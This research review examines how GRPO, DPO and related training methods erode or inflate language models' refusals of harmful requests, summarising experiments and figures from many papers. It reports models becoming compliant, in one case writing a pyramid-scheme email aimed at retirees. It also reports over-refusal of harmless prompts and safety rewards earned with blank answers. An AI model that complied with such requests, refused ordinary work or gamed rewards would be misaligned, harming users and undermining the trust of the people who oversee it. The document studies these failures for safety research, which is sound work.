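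Another difference is that Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four updates, whereas Tang and colleagues split theirs into sixteen, so Tang and colleagues' later updates relied on more outdated answers. If each of the 300 steps used a whole batch, their models also went through 4,800 updates, far more than the hundreds after which Zhu and colleagues saw a decline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not fail under these conditions, but the other two models might have done better with fewer updates or more recent answers.

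Some of the garbled text could come from a numerical mismatch between the sampling and training programs rather than from where the penalties moved the probability. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers increased this mismatch, and that giving the penalties more weight increased it further.

When the training also included rewards, the models withstood even stronger penalties. Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, starts by doubling the penalty on the most probable 20% of tokens in each wrong answer and the reward on the least probable 20% in each correct one. Both increases shrink to zero over the first 200 steps. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2% with the full method and 50.8% without the extra penalties.

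Doubling the penalties on tokens the model was confident in did not ruin its reasoning. A well-learned format tag would often be among a response's most probable tokens, so a method like this would temporarily double the direct penalty on it. The experiment did not involve such tags, but it is good evidence against a simple version of the worry that penalties erase a model's response format.

### Wrong answers that look right

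The effect of a penalty may also depend on which wrong answers receive it. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns more from plausible mistakes than from obvious ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. This model received the highest reward when its answer was wrong but in the correct format, and other models rated its reasoning highly.

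They then used these solutions as the dispreferred responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. This penalises another model's mistakes, unlike the on-policy penalties in the previous experiments. The target models had already gone through GRPO.

The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

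| Model | After GRPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training with plausible mistakes worked better than training with ordinary ones on all three models, but it improved on GRPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's headline improvement of 2.03% "over RL-trained models" matches the gap to a model that went through GRPO and then learned to imitate wrong solutions, not the gap to GRPO alone.

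In another experiment, Di and colleagues removed the format requirement from the reward of the model that wrote the mistakes, so it could produce wrong answers simply by leaving out the box or mangling the tags. DPO on these mistakes lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 31.5, whereas DPO on mistakes written with the requirement in place raised it to 34.5. Penalising malformed answers therefore does not always help, perhaps because the model can satisfy DPO by telling good formatting from bad without learning anything about the mathematics.

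These results are hard to reconcile with the theory of interference. Plausible mistakes resemble correct solutions, and the theory predicts that training on pairs of similar responses lowers the probability of the preferred response the most. But Di and colleagues reported accuracy, not probabilities, so the preferred solutions may have become less probable even though the model improved.

### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

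None of these experiments tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (published by Amazon), Cho, Song and colleagues examined six models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. They trained three themselves and took the other three from public releases. For comparison, they included two public models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. All eight started from versions of Qwen2.5.

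The models answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets, which covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other kinds of harm. A classifier marked each answer as harmful or not. Because it checked for harm rather than refusal, a vague but harmless reply counts the same as a refusal.

On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after SFT, but results differed between the starting models. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

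| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% (two models) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% (two models) |

The overall fall in the share of harmful answers comes from the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers most of the time to begin with and so had few refusals to lose. The three Instruct models are the better test, and their share of harmful answers rose in every case. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise was about four times its standard error, but its results on the other four test sets changed by no more than 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have left most refusals in place, but not necessarily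 all.

The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the two SFT models learned from different data and changed much more. They solved 60.0% and 53.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 16.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning and 13.3% before any of this training. A model that learns little is unlikely to lose behaviour it already had, so a fair test would compare refusals between models that had improved by the same amount.

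Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect refusals to survive. Let $g$ be the chance that a way of responding earns the reward, $s$ the chance that it is safe, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL term. If training reaches the best possible policy, the share of safe answers changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(s,\,e^{g/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{g/\beta}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the responses of the original model. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. This is plausible when the reward is for solving mathematics problems. It does not apply when the reward is for safety itself, because success and safety are then the same thing.

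The same algebra applies to any other trait, including a response format. If harmful and harmless answers use the tags equally often, the ideal policy keeps the tags. But the result describes only the end point of perfect training, not how responses interfere with each other along the way.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Two broader comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT help explain these results. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, one task at a time. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. GRPO improved the target task without a noticeable average loss on the others. SFT produced similar gains but a much larger loss. Because the average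 combines the safety tests with other tasks, it could hide a small loss of refusals.

Removing the KL term from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The source of the training data mattered more. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused substantial forgetting. The model forgot much less when it wrote new answers for SFT at the start of each pass through the data.

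*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the effect of penalties separately from that of on-policy data, which is sampled from the model during training. It compared on-policy and off-policy methods, each with and without penalties. Of the on-policy methods, GRPO uses penalties and the simpler 1-0 Reinforce does not. Both preserved earlier abilities better than the off-policy methods did, so penalties neither caused nor prevented forgetting in these experiments.

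Forgetting was predicted by how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, this accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.71$). On-policy training tends to move a model less because it can only adjust the probability of answers the model already produces, whereas SFT can pull the model towards answers it would never have written. When they used SFT to train a model to imitate the answers of one trained with reinforcement learning, the imitating model forgot no more than the other did at the same level of performance.

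The six benchmarks of the language models' earlier abilities covered areas such as common sense, knowledge and programming, but not refusals or response tags, so the result may not carry over to those. A model can keep nearly all its knowledge while losing a tag that a scorer needs, and that loss could occur even if its answers shift only slightly on average.

### Differences from the runs that failed

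Several differences could explain why these models kept their behaviour while the red-teaming model lost its format and the search agents collapsed, but researchers have varied only some of these factors.

| Possible explanation | Evidence from varying it |
|---|---|
| Fresh, on-policy answers | Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting of general abilities; neither tested response tags |
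| Rewards alongside penalties | Zhu and colleagues avoided the late decline by adding small rewards; Tang and colleagues needed both for two of three models |
| A starting model that already favours good answers | Tang and colleagues compared three models, but these differed in many ways |
| One turn instead of several | None that isolates it |
| A simple format | None that isolates it |

Training on on-policy data has the best experimental support as a protection against forgetting, but it does not distinguish the runs that kept their learned behaviour from those that lost it. The search agents also trained on answers they had just produced, with only two updates per batch, and they still collapsed. The use of rewards does not distinguish the two groups either, because GRPO gave the search agents both rewards and penalties.

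The number of turns is a more promising explanation, though still a conjecture. Rewards and penalties on shared tokens cancel less reliably over several turns. The search agents' responses also became less probable with each extra search, but that finding compares responses from one model rather than different training runs. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training the same model, in separate runs, on questions that need one search and on questions that need several, with the same reward and format.

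Researchers could vary the format just as easily by repeating the mathematics runs with penalties alone, requiring the model to write several pairs of tags, and recording how often it writes them correctly. If the model kept writing the tags correctly, a complex format would not be enough to cause the failures.

The task may matter most. Mathematics problems look very different from harmful requests, so penalising a wrong solution may have little effect on the hidden embeddings and parameters that produce a refusal. In safety training, the penalised answers and the refusals respond to the same prompts, so they should interfere with each other much more.

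## Preference training that reduced refusals it was meant to teach

In a 2024 safety experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to make them refuse harmful requests, but penalties of this kind made both models refuse less often.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 435 of the 450 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for measuring refusal, with about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model from the makers of SORRY-Bench labelled each response as a refusal or not. If the labels differed, the refusal became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model called PairRM picked the better response.

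Both models already refused most of the prompts, so few pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Llama refused 74.4% of the time before training, which by simple counting leaves fewer than 9% of its pairs with one response of each kind. (This is a rough estimate, because the refusal rate and the pairs come from different sampling temperatures.)

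Each model then trained on its pairs for one pass of DPO, or about twelve updates. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the test prompts. A rate measured on 65 prompts has a standard error of up to about six percentage points, so a drop of this size is detectable. Training with IPO instead of DPO also reduced refusals.

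One training prompt was a request for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original responses were one-sentence refusals followed by an offer to help with something else. After training on such pairs, the model wrote the email, with a subject line about the secrets to healthy living.

### How preferring one refusal can favour compliance

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can respond to the request about the neighbour's email account with a friendly refusal, a blunt refusal or a compliant answer. Two numbers describe how strongly each response refuses and how friendly it sounds. The model scores each response with a weighted sum of its two numbers, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The developers prefer the friendly refusal to the blunt one and make one DPO update with a step size of 1.

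| Response | Refusing, friendliness | Score change from the penalty | Score change from the reward | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly refusal (preferred) | 4, 1 | −2.4 | +3.4 | +1.0 | 0.40 → 0.37 |
| Blunt refusal (dispreferred) | 4, 0 | −3.2 | +3.2 | 0 | 0.40 → 0.13 |
| Compliant answer | 0, 2 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 | 0.20 → 0.50 |

As with "No" and "Never", the effects on what the two refusals share cancel out. The penalty reduces the weight on refusing, which lowers both scores, and the reward restores that weight. The only net change is a higher weight on friendliness, which raises the compliant answer's score most. The friendly refusal becomes nearly three times as likely as the blunt one, as intended, but both are less likely than before, and the model now complies half the time.

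Friendliness can't fully explain the real experiment, because Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. A random choice would favour the blunter refusal as often as the friendlier one. Drift may also have contributed. A pair of refusals contains almost no information about whether to refuse, so the updates can change the parameters behind refusal with nothing to correct them. Earlier studies had found that even SFT on harmless data can weaken refusals.

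Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals reduced refusals about as much as training on all the data, so the drop did not require mixed pairs, in which only one response refuses. Training only on pairs without refusals had the same effect, but this is less surprising because DPO directly rewards the preferred response, which in these pairs is not a refusal.

### When to expect the failure

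The risk grows as a model gets better at refusing, if developers keep drawing both responses in each pair from that model. If it refuses each time with probability 0.95, about 90% of pairs will contain two refusals and only 9.5% will contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Each successful round of preference training on a model's own responses could therefore make the next round less informative and more dangerous.

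The failure is much less likely when each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. In the invented example, training the model to prefer the friendly refusal over the compliant answer raises the weight on refusing. Even a step a tenth as large makes both refusals more likely and lowers the probability of compliance from 0.20 to 0.04.

Razin and colleagues tested pairs in which only the preferred response was a refusal, using human-labelled responses from a variety of other models. Refusal rates did not drop, and the preferred responses became more likely. The contrast between the responses is a plausible reason, but these runs also differed from the failed ones in using a learning rate five times lower and responses from other models. A cleaner test would use such pairs generated by the model itself, at the original learning rate.

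### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

Razin and colleagues tried two remedies on the original data. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently. This filter removed many pairs with two refusals or none, because they tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal.

The other remedy kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, which also trains the model to imitate the preferred response $y_w$:

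$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

For a single pair and a small step, the added term always raises the log-probability of the preferred response, at a rate of $\lambda \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\rVert^2$. A large enough $\lambda$ can therefore outweigh the interference from the penalty. Razin and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

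The table compares the remedies with ordinary DPO. The middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

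Adding an SFT term and filtering the preference pairs both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering worked better even though the SFT term had been tuned for refusals. But filtering also reduced the amount of training. It kept five per cent of the 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32, so one pass takes a single update instead of about twelve. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much the selection mattered.

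Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more. This fits the estimate that mixed pairs made up less than a tenth of Llama's data, since a larger selection has to include many pairs in which both responses have the same label. Developers might get much of the benefit by discarding all such pairs, which would take less compute than calculating CHES scores, but Razin and colleagues did not report testing this.

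### Later methods that limit displacement

Later papers have mostly built on this experiment without repeating it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, cites one of the Gemma responses as motivation and treats a pair as noisy when its two responses look similar to the model. The estimate of how much refusals drop therefore still comes from two small models from 2024.

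Several newer methods are designed to keep preferred responses probable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists Anchored Preference Optimization, which gives finer control over how each response's probability changes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. *DPO-Shift* (2025) weakens the dispreferred term for all pairs according to a schedule.

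Mouiche and Bahi compared their gate, which weakens the penalty on a response that is already improbable, with DPO-Shift and other methods. The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless behaviour.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on extra data, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 |
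| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with gate | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate also raised the likelihood of preferred responses in three larger models. The evaluation used likelihoods and pairwise judgements of response quality, not refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether the gate preserves refusals. Success in other settings may not carry over to refusal training, as it didn't for IPO. On Pythia-410M, IPO nearly stopped the decline in the likelihood of preferred responses, but in the refusal experiment it lowered their log-likelihood by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, more than DPO did.

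The gate might also react too late to protect refusals. Its main version halves the penalty only when the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities falls to 0.10. A refusal the model has just written starts well above that. A 50-token refusal with a geometric mean of 0.6 would have to lose about 90 units of log-probability before the gate halved the penalty. The preferred refusals in the 2024 experiment lost only 48 to 59 on average, and the model was already complying by then. The dispreferred refusals presumably lost more, but the gate could still have left most of the penalty in place during most of the damage. A second version of the gate looks at the least likely tokens and might react sooner, but it never removes more than 56% of the penalty.

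Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, did test their method on harmful requests. Suan's loss has two parts, written here with $\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the gap between the preferred and the dispreferred response:

$$L_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta + \tau) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

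The first part of Suan's loss makes the preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one, but its push soon weakens. With Suan's setting of $\tau = 1$, the push falls to a tenth of its maximum once the preferred response is about 3.3 times as likely as the other. DPO with the common setting $\beta = 0.1$ reaches that point only after the gap in log-probability has widened by 22, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by over three billion. The second part of Suan's loss pulls the probability of each response back towards its value under the reference model, whether it has risen or fallen.

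Cherednichenko and Klypa used supervised fine-tuning to teach base models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. They measured harmful answers on SORRY-Bench and three other test sets, and over-refusal on two more. Models trained with Suan avoided harmful answers nearly as well as those trained with DPO, refused fewer harmless requests and wrote better answers. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings for these qualities but used published defaults for the other methods.

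DPO also made these models safer. It was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, even though the preferred responses became less likely in the run where the researchers tracked their likelihood. Its main side effects were more over-refusal and lower quality, so this displacement can accompany too much refusal as well as too little.

The starting models and data were different, so this doesn't refute the 2024 result. The base models had learned to follow instructions from a general dataset, whereas the 2024 models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most harmful requests. To find out whether Suan or the gate prevents the earlier failure, researchers would have to take a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it on pairs of its own refusals.

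### What the training loss hides

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the model becomes less safe. In the invented example with two refusals, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 (with $\beta = 0.1$) as compliance rises from 20% to 50%. In the real experiment, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest one that lowered the loss by the end of training. The runs that removed most of Llama's refusals therefore passed the usual check for successful training, which is that the loss falls.

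The log-probability of preferred responses is more informative, but it also can't show on its own whether refusals rose or fell. For Gemma, it dropped by 45.7 after training on the filtered pairs, which increased refusals, and by 59.2 after training on all the pairs, which reduced them. The measure doesn't show whether the lost probability went to other refusals or to compliant answers.

Some decline is also unavoidable when the responses come from the model itself. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the average loss of log-probability over its own responses is

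$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \ge 0$$

Any change in the model's distribution therefore makes its old responses less likely on average, even if the change is an improvement. The equation is exact for responses sampled from the original model but not used in training. It is only approximate for the preferred responses, which training is meant to make more likely, but it helps explain why they lost probability even when refusals rose. The human-labelled responses came from other models, so they could become more likely on average.

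Developers can detect this failure by measuring the refusal rate before, during and after training, using a judge to label sampled answers to harmful prompts that were kept out of training. They also need to check answer quality, since a model that writes nonsense rarely gives harmful instructions. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ ruined a Llama model's output, so its rate of harmful answers no longer indicated how safe it was. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous would show whether a model with a higher refusal rate has become better at recognising harmful requests or just refuses more of everything.

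## Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

DPO has to penalise one response in every pair, even when both are refusals. Reinforcement learning on sampled answers avoids this if a scorer gives every safe answer 1 and every harmful answer 0. A GRPO group of only refusals then has equal scores and contributes no penalty. But the same is true of a group of only harmful answers, so GRPO does not correct them.

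### When every answer is harmful

In a 2026 paper on GRPO and safety, Chen and colleagues call this loss of signal "advantage collapse". It is severe on difficult prompts, where the chance $p$ of a safe answer is small, because the chance that a group of $G$ answers is mixed, given earlier as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, approaches zero as $p$ does.

Suppose a model refuses a disguised request for bomb-making instructions only 2% of the time. In a group of eight sampled answers, the chance that all are refusals is practically zero and the chance that none are is about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain a refusal that training could reinforce. Sampling 64 answers would raise this to about 73%, with eight times the sampling compute.

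A single refusal alongside seven harmful answers gets a large advantage, +2.65, but this does not make up for its rarity. The strength of a group's update depends on the factor $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ from the earlier formula, where $k$ is the number of safe answers. For groups of eight, this factor averages about 0.40 when $p$ is 0.02 and about 3.7 when $p$ is 0.5. Updates are therefore about nine times stronger on prompts that the model answers safely half the time than on prompts that it nearly always answers harmfully.

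A finer score does not solve the problem, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If four harmful answers score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for safety, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The group now produces a strong update, but the update reinforces two harmful answers and gives the model no example of a refusal.

### How harmful answers can become more varied

Chen and colleagues also found that, on difficult harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers stayed high during GRPO while the answers became more varied in meaning. They call this unsafe diversification and attribute it to the entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly.

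When all the advantages for a prompt are zero, only the KL term and the entropy bonus remain in the objective. With weights $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$, the policy that maximises them is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so $\alpha$ is ½ and each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. If the model has three harmful ways to answer, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The rarer answers become more likely, but the model is no safer.

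The mathematics is correct but assumes an unusually large entropy bonus. Zhu and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in their mathematics runs, which is ten thousand times smaller. Without a bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the best policy is the reference model, so the trained model would still give harmful answers, but its answers would not become more varied.

The proof also assumes that every response the model can reach is harmful. If refusals are included, the same formula can make them more likely. For a model that complies in one way with probability 0.98 and refuses with probability 0.02, taking square roots raises the chance of a refusal to 12.5%. If the 0.98 is instead spread evenly over 49 harmful answers, the chance of a refusal stays at 2%, because all fifty responses start out equally likely. So whether an entropy bonus helps or hurts depends on how many ways the model has of complying.

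The entropy bonus may not be the only reason the harmful answers become more varied. Penalising a common harmful answer moves probability to its likely alternatives, and if those are also harmful, the variety of harmful answers increases. Repeating the training with an entropy weight of zero would test whether this happens without the bonus.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) report contrary evidence in *Beyond SFT*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model for safety with REINFORCE++, another algorithm that needs no value network, and measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a model often reconsiders its approach. On harmful prompts, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.09 after training, so the model became more certain of how to continue. But they measured this on text written by the original model, so the result does not show how varied the trained model's own answers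 were.

### Mixed results from plain GRPO

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek distillations, which are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They used the classifier Llama-Guard-3 to judge the models' answers to three sets of harmful prompts. They tested over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows percentages before and after ordinary GRPO, with reasoning scores averaged over four benchmarks.

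| Model | Harmful on HarmBench | Harmful on StrongREJECT | Harmful on WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21 → 32.56 | 8.31 → 31.95 | 43.00 → 34.45 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 74.47 → 75.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 27.74 | 4.47 → 2.24 | 38.35 → 30.10 | 0.40 → 2.00 | 76.08 → 78.07 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.98 → 31.89 | 63.58 → 23.96 | 53.15 → 36.50 | 1.20 → 6.40 | 69.18 → 67.53 |
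| DeepSeek 8B | 52.33 → 18.77 | 53.99 → 7.70 | 49.70 → 12.40 | 0.40 → 25.60 | 67.68 → 63.33 |

Penalising harmful answers usually made the models safer and did not cause the general collapse of refusals that DPO had. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose harmful answers on StrongREJECT nearly quadrupled to 31.95%, or 100 of 313 prompts. This result is odd because the same model improved on the other two tests and the larger Qwen3 model improved on all three. A misplaced decimal point could explain it, since 10 harmful answers would be 3.195%, although the paper's average uses the higher figure.

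Over-refusal rose most in the models whose harmful answers fell most. The eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had by far the largest safety improvement relative to its starting point, but it went from refusing one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to refusing 64. Its reasoning also got worse, mostly on the 2024 AIME problems, where its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 37.9%. The pattern across models is suggestive at best because it is based on only four of them.

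Advantage collapse may not be the only cause of the Qwen3 models' weak results. The KL weight of 1 was 25 times the one in *DeepSeekMath*, which would hold the models close to their original behaviour. The researchers also trained only small matrices added to the attention layers.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from using GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The average of four rates (three for harmful answers and one for over-refusal) fell from 48.2% to 37.0%, while the model's reasoning average rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%.

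Jia and colleagues started from the same seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as Chen and colleagues. The model's refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful prompts derived from regulations and company policies, rose from 26% to 66%. Its accuracy on each of four reasoning benchmarks also rose, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. With Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 40% to 58%, and reasoning accuracy held steady or improved on three benchmarks but fell by 1.2 points on the fourth.

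These runs are good evidence that training with a safety reward need not damage reasoning. They are weaker evidence that it improves judgement about safety, because Jia and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on AIR-Bench.

The algorithm may have helped too. In its standard form, REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over a whole batch, so it still penalises a group of harmful answers to one prompt if answers to other prompts score higher. These penalties make the sampled answers less likely but give the model no example of a refusal, so the probability could move to other harmful answers, as in the earlier example where penalising an unusual compliant answer made ordinary compliance more likely.

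### Refusing harmless requests

A reward that covers only harmful prompts does not reinforce answering harmless ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger rise in over-refusal than Chen and colleagues found. Its results for ordinary GRPO include the weighted share of harmful requests that a model did not comply with and the average over-refusal on three sets of 100 harmless prompts.

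| Model | Harmful requests resisted | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 46.4% → 99.9% | 1.7% → 74.3% | 67.7% → 63.9% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 60.9% → 99.5% | 3.0% → 42.3% | 74.8% → 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% → 99.6% | 12.3% → 34.0% | 81.8% → 77.7% |

On one of the three sets, the seven-billion-parameter model refused 94 of the 100 harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues had started from the same model and measured an over-refusal rate of 6.4%, but their version gave far more harmful answers.

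Liu and colleagues' experiment differed in selecting harmful training prompts of moderate difficulty. This excluded prompts on which the model almost always complied, so more groups contained both safe and harmful answers. This could explain why GRPO was so effective at teaching refusal in their experiment, though the two studies also used different rewards and training settings.

Interference may explain why refusals spread to harmless requests. A question about defending a website against an attack shares many words with a request to carry one out, so the model may represent the two similarly. If so, rewarding the model for refusing the harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one. This spillover can make the model refuse too often after safety training, whereas it weakened refusals in the DPO experiment.

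The timing also fits. Over-refusal in the runs by Liu and colleagues rose during the first 100 steps, by which time the reward had almost reached its maximum. The updates then became much smaller because of advantage collapse at the safe end of the scale. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests produces mixed groups as rarely as one that refuses 2%. At that point the reward on harmful prompts changes the model little, and it never measured whether the model could still answer harmless ones.

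Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem in a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. When they trained it only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They point out that blank or irrelevant answers can also earn a full safety reward, so a model can score well without reasoning about the request.

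TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) combines harmful prompts with ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that look suspicious, and scores the answers to both harmless kinds for helpfulness. The mixtures tested contained between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also refused more harmless requests and reasoned more briefly. Including the suspicious-looking prompts reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe, so the kind of harmless prompts matters as well as their number.

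Liu and colleagues built such prompts automatically. They masked each word of a harmful request in turn to find which words most affected the model's refusal, then had GPT-4o write a harmless request using those words. With these prompts and a second change to training, over-refusal in the seven-billion-parameter model was 31.0% instead of 74.3%. With the second change alone, it was 70.0%, so the prompts account for nearly all of the improvement. The share of harmful requests resisted dropped slightly with both changes, from 99.9% to 97.1%.

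The second change addressed a less obvious side effect, which was that refusals came to depend on the chat template, the markers that software puts around a user's message. Removing the template lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's resistance to harmful requests by an average of 1.2 percentage points before training and 6.5 points after GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly safer without the template before training, but after training it was 11.7 points less safe without it. Qwen3-4B does not fit the pattern, since its gap was already 13.8 points before training and stayed almost the same.

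To weaken this dependence, Liu and colleagues took answers that had passed the safety check and trained the model to give them even when it could not attend to the template's tokens. The gap in the seven-billion-parameter model was then 3.6 points, compared with 12.9 when they used only the harmless prompts. A model can therefore keep its format and its refusals in normal use but become more likely to lose the refusals when the format changes.

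### Beacon: safe examples and limits on harmless prompts

Chen and colleagues developed a method called Beacon to restore the missing signal without causing over-refusal. On harmful prompts, it adds an SFT term that trains the model to imitate a safe reference response:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference response and $T$ is its number of tokens. This term still has an effect when all eight sampled answers are harmful, because it does not compare them with each other. The reference includes the reasoning as well as the final refusal, so imitating it can also reinforce the format the model is supposed to use when refusing. The term resembles the SFT term that protected refusals in DPO, except that the example does not have to come from a pair.

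The references come from Lee and colleagues, who obtained them from the models themselves. They told a model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then kept its response if a safety classifier accepted it. During training they removed the instruction, so the model learned to refuse without being told to.

Without the instruction, this kind of data collection has the same problem as GRPO. When Lee and colleagues kept only prompts on which five ordinary answers in a row were safe, the training data came mostly from prompts that the model already handled well. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B's average error on the three harmful-prompt tests and XSTest rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. With data collected using the instruction, it fell to 4.5%. The model could already refuse but rarely did so on the difficult prompts.

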